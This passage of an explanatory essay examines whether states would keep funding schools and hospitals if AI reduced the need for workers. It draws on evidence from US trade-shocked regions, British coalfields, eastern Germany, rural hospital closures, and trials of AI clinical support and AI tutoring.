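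For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age adults with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points. About three-quarters of that fall came from people leaving the labor force, and roughly one in ten of those who lost work went onto federal disability insurance. Government payments to individuals, including medical benefits, rose by $58 a year per resident. Disability insurance accounted for $8.40 of that, and the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade accounted for only 23 cents. Most of this help didn't require a new vote in Congress, because people qualified for programs that already existed.

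*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that areas exposed to Chinese imports still had lower employment and income per person in 2019, although the imports had leveled off around 2010. Transfers remained higher in these areas but replaced little of the lost income. Most of the extra money came through Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support people who have retired or are too disabled to work. Spending on programs for poor households hardly changed.

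In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers and found that by 2019 exposed areas had gained more jobs than they had lost. But the share of adults with a job was still about one percentage point lower in areas with one standard deviation more exposure. More than half of the gross job gains were in health care and education, including hospitals, nursing homes and schools. Young people and newcomers filled many of the new jobs, while former factory workers often stayed out of work. Federal pensions and health insurance probably paid for much of this growth, since the new jobs largely served local families and older people who had stopped working.

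Services that depended on local revenue did worse. In *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, Feler and Senses (2017) applied the same method to local budgets. American local governments raised about 61% of their revenue themselves, and property taxes made up around 80% of their tax revenue. In the working-paper version, Feler and Senses estimate that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered house values by 5.4% and locally raised revenue by 2.9%, compared with less exposed areas. Grants did not rise to compensate. Spending per resident fell by 0.9% on education, 2.4% on public transport, 6.8% on public housing and 7.7% on welfare. Spending on public safety held steady, but property crime rose by 3.5%.

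Schools also had more pupils per teacher. Other research found that fewer teenagers dropped out in these areas, apparently because jobs for unskilled workers had become scarce. Losing local jobs thus increased demand for schooling, but these pupils could still hope that a diploma would get them a job elsewhere.

Between 2000 and 2007, the quarter of areas with the largest increase in imports took in about $4,100 more in imports per worker than the quarter with the smallest. If the effects are proportional, the hardest-hit areas spent nearly 4% less per resident on education and about 30% less on welfare than they otherwise would have. Local sources paid for 36% of education spending and 42% of welfare spending, a difference too small to explain why welfare lost so much more. Local politicians probably protected the schools, which most families use, at the expense of services for the poor.

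These are relative declines, because education spending per pupil rose in both groups of areas over the period. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”*, found the results generally robust to other ways of constructing the sample. The most worrying result for an AI-rich state is that grants to a local area fell when the rest of its state was also struggling, so state governments could help one town in trouble but not all of them at once.

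### British coalfields and eastern Germany

Britain and Germany pay for more of these services nationally. The British coal industry employed 237,000 people in 1980, and its last large deep mine closed in 2015. Central government funds most school spending in England and nearly all of the National Health Service, and gives more health money to areas with older and sicker people. Closing the mines therefore did not remove the main source of money for local schools and hospitals.

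*The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) describes how the former coalfields, home to 5.7 million people, have fared since the mines closed.

| | Former coalfields | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Employee jobs per 100 residents of working age | 57 | 75 |
| Unemployment rate | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Residents claiming disability benefits | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| Life expectancy, men | 78 | 79 |
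| Life expectancy, women | 82 | 83 |
| Working-age residents with a degree-level qualification | 34% | 44% |

The low unemployment rate is misleading because it leaves out people who are not looking for work. One in six residents aged 16–64 claims an out-of-work benefit, many because of ill health.

School results in the coalfields are much closer to the average than the share of people with degrees. In 2022–23, six mainly coalfield authorities scored between 43.9 and 46.2 on a measure of 16-year-olds' exam grades, compared with an English average of 46.4. The coalfields have far fewer graduates largely because young people leave for university and do not come back, so their schools have kept producing qualified workers for employers elsewhere in the country. Life expectancy in the coalfields rose by about a year between the late 2000s and the mid-2010s, but the gap with the rest of Britain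 did not close.

Regions that depend on central money are vulnerable when the government cuts it. After 2010 the British government cut grants to councils, and poor areas lost most because they relied on grants most. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that between 2010–11 and 2024–25, core funding per resident fell by 26% in real terms for councils in the most deprived areas and by 11% for those in the least deprived. The government protected the National Health Service and, to a lesser extent, schools, both of which voters across the country use. It made much deeper cuts to youth clubs, libraries and other council services.

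Eastern Germany lost jobs faster than the coalfields. After reunification in 1990, factories that had sold to a closed market had to compete with western firms, and employment fell by about a third within three years. Each year during the 1990s, western Germany sent roughly 4–5% of its output east, largely through national programs such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Eastern hospitals got modern equipment, and eastern pensioners received far more than they had under communism.

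Deaths among eastern German men rose briefly around 1990, but then health improved quickly. In 1990, eastern men died on average more than three years younger than western men, and eastern women more than two years younger than western women. Within about two decades, the women's gap had almost closed and the men's had shrunk to between one and two years. Eastern schools also did well. In a national mathematics test in 2012, ninth-graders in Saxony came first, ahead of those in Thuringia and Brandenburg, which are also eastern states. Unemployment in the region had been close to 20% as recently as 2005.

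The east had unusual advantages, including a government committed to making living conditions equal across the country and a western population about four times as large to share the cost. Some of the health gains came from replacing outdated medicine and cleaning up pollution. But the region is strong evidence that services can improve while demand for local labor collapses, if a national government is willing to pay.

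### When too few people are left to use a service

Eastern Germany also closed more than a thousand schools because it had fewer children, not because the government had lost interest in schools. Births there fell by about 60% between 1989 and 1994, and many young adults moved west.

Schools have also closed across Japan, where births fell from about 2.1 million in 1973 to under 700,000 in 2024. The education ministry counted 8,850 public school closures from fiscal year 2004 to 2023, or more than 400 a year. Japanese employers are short of workers, so a lack of demand for labor cannot explain the closures. The national government pays a third of teachers' salaries in compulsory education and gives poorer areas further grants. Japanese 15-year-olds still score near the top in international tests. When schools close, villages lose a meeting place and children travel further, but the state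 has continued to teach them.

In the rural United States, it is harder to tell whether hospitals closed for lack of patients or because of neglect. Sheps Center's *Rural Hospital Closures*, a count by researchers at the University of North Carolina, lists 197 hospitals that have closed or stopped admitting inpatients since 2005. Of these, 109 no longer provide any care. The count leaves out hospitals that became "rural emergency hospitals", which qualify for extra federal money. CHQPR's *Rural Hospitals at Risk of Closing*, by a policy group that studies how hospitals get paid, reports that 44 hospitals have given up inpatient care since the start of 2023 to get this money.

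Low use is part of the reason. Suppose it costs $6 million a year to keep an emergency department open day and night. That comes to $300 a visit with 20,000 visits a year, but $1,200 a visit with 5,000. If insurers pay $500 a visit, the busier hospital makes money and the other loses $3.5 million a year. Rural areas have too few patients to cover the fixed cost, even though those patients are no less ill than city patients.

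Some evidence suggests that hospitals are more likely to close where patients have another one nearby. ASPE cites a study of financially troubled rural hospitals in which each extra mile to the nearest other hospital reduced the odds of closure by 9.7%. Political choices also seem to matter. Becker's Hospital Review's *State-by-state breakdown of 130 rural hospital closures* notes that closures were heavily clustered in states that had refused to expand Medicaid. Those states may differ in other ways, but refusing federal money for poor patients made it harder for their hospitals to survive.

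The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Why 720 Rural Hospitals Are at Risk of Closing* (2026) reports CHQPR's finding that about a third of rural hospitals are at risk, and that private insurance is a bigger reason than Medicare or Medicaid. A government could pay hospitals a fixed sum to stay open regardless of how many patients they treat, as it does for fire stations. A closure that begins with low use can therefore still involve neglect if the state could have paid to keep the service within reach but chose not to.

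When Congress cut Medicaid in July 2025, it also created a rural health fund worth $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, after senators from rural states objected to the cuts. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025), half of the money goes to the states in equal shares and half according to rural health needs and the likely impact of their plans. Every state gets $100 million a year from the first half, however few rural residents it has. In the first year, state awards ranged from $147 million to $281 million (CMS, 2025).

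Becker's Hospital Review reports a projection that the law's Medicaid cuts will take $155 billion out of rural areas over ten years, about three times what the fund will pay out. States do not have to pass the fund's money on to local hospitals. Rural voters had enough influence to win some compensation but could not stop the cuts.

### Why health worsened while spending held up

Better funding does not guarantee better health. In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that the death rate among white Americans aged 45–54 had risen between 1999 and 2013, after decades of decline. The rate rose by 34 deaths per 100,000 in the whole group, and by 134 among those with no education beyond high school. Drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and liver disease, which Case and Deaton later called "deaths of despair", accounted for much of the rise. American health spending per person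 was already the highest in the world and was still growing.

Case and Deaton blame the long decline in good jobs for people without a college degree. In their account, men without steady work became less likely to marry, belong to a union or go to church, and so lost much of what had given their lives structure. They also blame the health care system, because doctors prescribed large amounts of addictive painkillers and the rising cost of employers' health insurance discouraged firms from hiring less educated workers.

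The economist Christopher Ruhm disputes how much the economy contributed to the rise in drug deaths. Comparing counties, he found that worsening economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the rise, and argued that the availability of dangerous drugs mattered far more. A study of the painkiller OxyContin supports him. The drug's manufacturer marketed it less in five states that required doctors to file a special copy of each opioid prescription, and overdose deaths grew more slowly in those states for many years.

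But there is also good evidence that losing jobs can lead to more deaths. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that counties more exposed to Chinese imports had larger increases in fatal overdoses, especially among white adults of working age. Another study compared manufacturing counties near car plants that closed with similar counties whose plants stayed open. Five years after a closure, deaths from opioid overdoses were about 85% higher than they would otherwise have been. The two explanations are compatible, because plant closures may make more people vulnerable while the local drug supply determines how many of them die.

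Eastern Germany suggests that mass job loss does not have to shorten lives. It lost a larger share of its jobs than most American factory towns, but easterners kept their health insurance, received more generous benefits and did not face a flood of prescription opioids. Britain is a more mixed case, since drug deaths are high in Scotland and northeast England, which both lost much of their heavy industry. Rising death rates in an AI-rich state might therefore mean that people were suffering from the loss of work in ways that hospitals could not easily treat, and would not prove that the state had neglected its hospitals.

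### From an idle region to an idle country

People with jobs elsewhere paid for the services in all of these regions. An AI-rich state would have no such workers, but it could tax its productive sector. In the earlier example, if the local tax base halved but AI revenue allowed central grants to double, the town that raised 20% of its budget locally would have $17,000 per pupil. The town that raised 80% locally would have only $8,000, less than before. In countries that rely on local taxes, schools could therefore decline while the national treasury grew richer, unless those countries changed how they funded schools.

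The regional cases are a better test for hospitals than for schools. A child in a former mining town may grow up to work and pay tax in London, so the British government still has an economic reason to educate her. That reason would disappear if London didn't need workers either. But governments kept treating former miners who would never work again, in regions with little economic power.

They did this mostly through national systems that the employed majority also used. Voters in London who wanted a good health service for themselves were also supporting one for the coalfields, because one tax-funded system served both. In a country without work, most voters would still want good public hospitals, but the taxpayers funding them might use private ones. The majority could outvote these taxpayers, as unemployed and poor South Africans have done to win cash grants, but it could no longer rely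 on them to want the same service for themselves.

Being able to move away also protected people in these regions. On balance, more than a million people left eastern Germany, which reduced the number who needed support and pressed politicians to improve conditions for those who stayed. In the United States, people moved away less than economists had expected. Autor and colleagues found that exposed areas with many graduates lost population, while those with few graduates did not, although their employment fell further. If AI reduced demand for labor everywhere, even graduates would gain little by moving, and a government that neglected its people would have less reason to worry that they might leave.

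## Whether cheap AI tutoring and medicine would reach everyone

Hospitals and schools in regions without work stayed open because regions with work paid large sums to support them. If AI taught children and diagnosed patients for almost nothing, much weaker motives, such as mild sympathy or a slight fear of protest, might be enough to sustain those services. This is a good argument, but it applies only to the parts of schooling and medicine that AI makes cheap.

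### How much of the cost AI could remove

Teaching staff account for 58% of spending in public primary and secondary schools on average, according to the OECD's *How are countries balancing teaching staff compensation with broader education investment?* The share varies by country from under 45% to over 75%. Most of the rest goes on other staff, meals, heating and materials, and less than a tenth goes on constructing and repairing buildings.

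Teachers also keep order, notice bruises and stop children from wandering off, so a school would still need adults in the room if AI gave the lessons. The table applies the OECD average to the earlier figure of $12,000 for a school year and assumes the AI is free.

| | Cost per pupil | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers give the lessons, as now | $12,000 | – |
| AI gives the lessons, and as many supervisors work for half of a teacher's pay | $8,520 | 29% |
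| AI gives the lessons, and nobody replaces the teachers | $5,040 | 58% |
| Pupils learn from AI at home | $0 | 100% |

Free instruction therefore makes education free only if the state stops providing schools.

Medical advice is a fairly small part of health spending. *The Earnings and Labor Supply of U.S. Physicians* (Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues, 2025) uses tax records to show that American doctors earn an average of $350,000 a year, but that their earnings make up only 8.6% of national health spending. Doctors' bills, which also cover their assistants and offices, come to about a fifth, according to *Government payments and labor market fundamentals combine to drive physicians’ high earnings*, by the same economists. Some of that fifth pays for operations rather than advice.

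The saving also depends on the illness. These two treatments have invented but plausible prices.

| | Chest infection | Hip replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations and diagnosis | $90 | $1,500 |
| Drugs or implant | $10 | $4,500 |
| Surgery, nursing, physiotherapy and equipment | – | $14,000 |
| Total | $100 | $20,000 |
| Total if advice is free | $10 | $18,500 |

AI could save more than this by handling bills, appointments and records. Estimates usually put administration at 15% to 30% of American health care spending, though other countries spend less on it.

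If free AI cut the cost of schools by 58% and of health care by 20%, public spending on the two would fall from about 12% of national income to about 8%. A government that gave 0.3% of national income purely out of generosity, roughly what rich countries give in foreign aid, could then pay for just under 4% of these services instead of 2.5%.

A state with the same generosity could easily pay for the AI. If tutoring software cost $300 per pupil and a sixth of the population were at school, the bill would be $50 per resident, which is less than 0.1% of GDP in a country with a GDP of $60,000 per person. So a state with only weak motives to provide these services could probably put a tutor and a medical adviser on every phone, but could not keep today's schools and hospitals open.

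Robots could eventually lower the remaining costs by nursing patients, performing surgery and cleaning. Before that, mass unemployment might let states hire people who could find no other work to supervise classrooms or care for patients, for much less than teachers and nurses earn now.

### AI in the clinic

The best evidence on AI in ordinary medicine comes from Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD. Penda's software, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes how the software helped an officer named Njeri pick up the sound of a heart defect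 in an infant. She says she would otherwise have sent the infant home.

An early study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits. Clinical officers who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients got better. They randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

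The tool did improve care in other ways. Experts who did not treat the patients were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when an officer had used the tool. Running it cost 4 cents a patient. Average spending on antibiotics, nearly $4 a patient, fell by about 15 cents with AI, which more than covered that cost.

Some of the reasons for the small effect on health lay outside the software. Experts rated about 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious warnings as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers followed only 20% of them in full and ignored 23%. Of the 285 adults in the two groups who learned that they had high blood pressure, only 59 started treatment, though some may have been right to wait for a second reading. Officers classified about 3,000 people as at risk of diabetes but tested only 166. Penda's clinics also already had unusually good standards,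 so the tool might help more in worse clinics.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has produced much more dramatic results, but in simulations. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the system and individual physicians worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases, the AI diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials and 22% for those without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians could not consult specialists, as they would in a hospital. Microsoft plans a study with real patients in Boston.

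A correct diagnosis still requires tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, MAI-DxO was right in 79.9% of cases at an estimated cost of $2,397 per case. A more expensive setting was right in 85.5% at $7,184 per case, so each additional correct diagnosis cost about $85,000. A government that cared little about its patients could choose the cheaper setting, and few patients would know.

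Free AI advice can raise the total cost of care. In a comparison of 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). If a visit now costs $60 for the doctor and $40 for tests, removing the doctor's fee but multiplying the cost of tests by 3.2 would raise the total from $100 to $128. Better design can prevent this, since MAI-DxO matched an ordinary model's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. But a state that wanted to save money might instead refuse to pay for the tests its software recommended.

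Patients get less from AI when they use it without a clinician. In a randomized study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems. When researchers entered the descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots identified one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them, partly because they left out important details. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis for now.

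### AI as a tutor

AI can already teach motivated students about as well as a human tutor. In the summer of 2026, *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admission test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI planned the lessons and wrote the exercises with little guidance. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent learning gains, defined as gains that differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). That margin is generous, because many successful teaching programs raise scores by about that much.

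De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested AI tutoring in Nigerian secondary schools for the World Bank. Pupils chosen by lottery spent six weeks in after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. The pilot cost about $48 a pupil. These pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the program's own test than pupils who lost the lottery, enough to lift an average pupil above about 62% of the others, and 0.21 higher on the regular school exam. But teachers guided the sessions, and pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from more teaching time. Pupils with better grades gained more, as did those with richer parents.

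Ordinary chatbots can help too, depending on how students use them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterward and 0.21 higher a week later. Most asked it to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays that day, but they had lost the advantage a week later, when they wrote without it.

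Those undergraduates had a fixed time to study and money at stake. Teenagers doing homework may take more shortcuts. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a trial in 2025 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in mathematics practice, but after losing access they did 17% worse on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, largely avoided the harm.

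Teachers' involvement also mattered in the largest recent trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students did better in supervised exams. Most of the evidence of success thus comes from AI that people chose, adapted or supervised. Less of it comes from ordinary schools, as *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) points out.

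Pupils also have to use the software. Laurence Holt, an education technology specialist, noted in 2024 that developers of several mathematics programs reported impressive gains for students who used them as recommended, but only about 5% of students did. A pupil who never expected to need a job might have even less reason to use one.

### What governments are introducing

Estonia has gone furthest in making AI part of a national school system. Its program, AI Leap, began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary students and is now expanding to vocational schools. Its director, Ivo Visak, knew of no vocational school that did not want to join, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. AI Leap trains teachers and supplies software. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026),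 in the same newspaper, reports that 95% of nearly 800 teachers surveyed in the program in spring 2026 had used AI at work. In late 2024, 47% of the teachers in an earlier survey had never used it at work.

El Salvador agreed in December 2025 to bring Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. In January 2026 the government in England announced AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year and said schools would have them by the end of 2027. A national subsidy for human tutoring had ended in 2024. The willingness to fund software after that subsidy ended supports the argument that lower costs help tutoring reach more pupils.

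Governments have been more cautious about letting AI treat patients. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals began with about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances such as opioids. Patients paid $4 per renewal and still had to buy the drugs.

All of these governments still need workers. Estonia presents AI Leap partly as a way to keep its economy competitive, so its support for the program is weak evidence of what a state would do without that motive.

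### Why a remedy that costs cents goes unused

Oral rehydration salts show that a cheap treatment can fail to reach many of the people who need it. A packet of sugar and salts costs a few cents to make, and a parent can mix it with clean water at home. The solution prevents most deaths from dehydration. Yet fewer than half of the world's children with diarrhea receive it, and diarrhea still kills more than 400,000 children under five each year.

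Many of these children do see somebody who could prescribe the salts. In a 2024 study, Zachary Wagner, Manoj Mohanan and colleagues sent actors posing as parents of a two-year-old with diarrhea to more than 2,000 private health care providers in India. Nearly all providers know that the salts work, but many believe that parents want something stronger, such as antibiotics. Providers were 27 percentage points more likely to prescribe rehydration salts when the actor asked for them. The researchers estimate that mistaken beliefs about what parents want explain 42% of the failures to prescribe, while shortages of the salts explain only 6% and the higher profit on other drugs 5%.

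Free medicine is also more useful when people already have it at home than when they have to walk an hour to get it. In a Ugandan trial that Wagner and others published in 2019, health workers brought free packets of the salts to people's homes before anybody was ill. Families then used them in 77% of cases of diarrhea, compared with 56% in villages without the deliveries.

Bangladesh managed to reach almost everyone. In the 1980s BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, sent women to more than 12 million households to teach mothers to mix oral rehydration solution for diarrhea from salt, sugar and water. Supervisors later tested some of the mothers, and BRAC paid the teachers according to how much those mothers remembered. The ingredients cost almost nothing, and most of the money and effort went into making sure people used them.

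A state with weak motives to teach and treat people is likely to skimp on following up with those who drop out. It can quickly buy every child a license for an AI tutor, but finding the children who have stopped logging in, or the patients who never collect their pills, takes persistence. An elected government might also neglect such failures because, like chronic hunger in India, they rarely make the news.

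AI has some advantages over rehydration salts. It can reach people by phone without a health worker's visit, and it can remind them, answer their questions and repeat explanations as often as they need. It might have helped in the Indian clinics by telling parents to ask for the salts. But someone would still have to stock the salts, and the families who most needed the advice might have no phone. About a quarter of the world's people were still offline in 2025.

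### Companies and open models

Much of this help already reaches people without any government providing it. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Contractor and Reyes cite research showing that people of college age send nearly half of its messages, and that more than a quarter of those concern learning. In an early 2024 survey in Estonia, 90% of upper-secondary students had used AI for their studies, well over a year before AI Leap began.

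Companies offer free versions of their AI because some users will later pay and the rest can be shown advertisements, which OpenAI began testing in the United States in early 2026. Neither reason would apply if most users had no money. People without jobs might therefore depend on a basic income to keep their free tutor, since advertisers want to reach people who have money to spend. A company could also keep serving them out of habit or goodwill, which would cost it little as long as answers stayed cheap to produce.

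Open models, which anyone can download, give people more security because neither a government nor a company can easily withdraw a copy that already runs on somebody's laptop. A charity or a town could run one for local residents at a cost that a few donors could meet. The model would slowly become outdated, though, and medical advice that doesn't account for a new drug or epidemic can be dangerous. Companies now train the best open models at great expense, for commercial or national reasons, and may not keep publishing them.

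Companies and volunteers are unlikely to provide surgery for free. If the state didn't provide it either, people without jobs might learn from a free AI diagnosis that they need a new hip but have no way to get the operation.

### Software for some and people for others

It is no longer clear that the rich would get better instruction or diagnosis if they kept human teachers and doctors while people without jobs got software. In *StudentBench*, choosing a human tutor over an AI one for the GRE brought no measurable gain. Patients who insisted on a doctor working without AI might also get a worse diagnosis.

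The rich would more likely have both, and their software would be better. AI companies already reserve their most capable models, or most of the time on them, for paying customers. An AI that can spend an hour on a difficult case and order $7,000 of tests provides a different service from one that gives a quick answer and recommends rest. Still, good software for everyone would cost a state far less than good doctors for everyone, so this gap should be easier to close than today's.

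The larger inequality would be in what software cannot supply. A child taught at home by an excellent AI tutor still misses everything else a school provides, and patients who get good advice from AI may still wait years for surgery.

The Nigerian results also suggest that pupils would not all learn equally well from the same software. Better-off pupils were more used to computers and gained more. Personal help from teachers could narrow the gap, but a government would be trying to save money on teachers.

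### Depending on one supplier

A state that closed its schools in favor of one company's tutor would have a weak bargaining position when it renewed the contract. If its only alternative were to hire teachers again at $6,960 a pupil, a supplier that started at $300 could raise its price a lot. A rival or an open model that taught nearly as well for $350 would limit the increase, as long as the state could transfer its pupils' records and lessons to the new system.

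In the first half of 2026, a University of Tartu team assessed Estonia's program for the AI Leap Foundation and identified 12 risks, including a price rise that burdens the state budget, a service failure that interrupts teaching, a data breach, and an outside provider whose system conveys values that conflict with Estonia's. Building its own system would make Estonia less dependent on outside providers, but the team warns that a domestic system might be worse and less secure than a foreign one.

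These risks have precedents. In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. OpenAI blocked users in China from its developer services in 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, avoids questions about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A government whose pupils and patients all relied on a foreign AI system would have to consider the wishes of the supplier and the supplier's government.

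Citizens would face a similar imbalance with whoever controlled the service at home. Daily conversations with an AI tutor would reveal what a child thinks, and perhaps what the parents say at dinner. Conversations with an AI medical adviser would reveal drinking, pregnancies and depression. Authoritarian rulers have paid for such information before, so they might keep these services running long after they lost interest in anybody's education or health. The service would then be free and universal, but people would have reason to hide their symptoms from it. Blocking one person's account would also be easier and less noticeable than expelling a pupil or turning a patient away from a hospital.

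An independent regulator, limits on storing conversations and a right to switch suppliers would all reduce this power. Open models that run on people's own devices would reduce it further, because nobody else needs to see the conversation.

### Better than what many people have now

For many people, the alternative to AI is poor teaching or poor medical care. Nearly all South African fourth-graders have a teacher, yet most cannot read well. Agweyu and colleagues cite research showing that 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. A reliable second opinion for 4 cents could do a lot of good there, even if the first large trial could not show a benefit.

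Cutting such a service would also be hard to justify. Ending a tutoring program that cost $300 a pupil would save about $50 per resident, and every family that used it would notice. The program would not have thousands of employees to defend it, but a finance minister could find bigger savings almost anywhere else. Its low cost probably protects the software itself, as long as somebody keeps it up to date.

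The low cost of AI tutoring does not protect schools. A government would save $300 a pupil by withdrawing the AI tutor, but $11,700 by using it to replace a school year that costs $12,000. A state that no longer had an economic reason to educate children would be much more tempted to replace schools.
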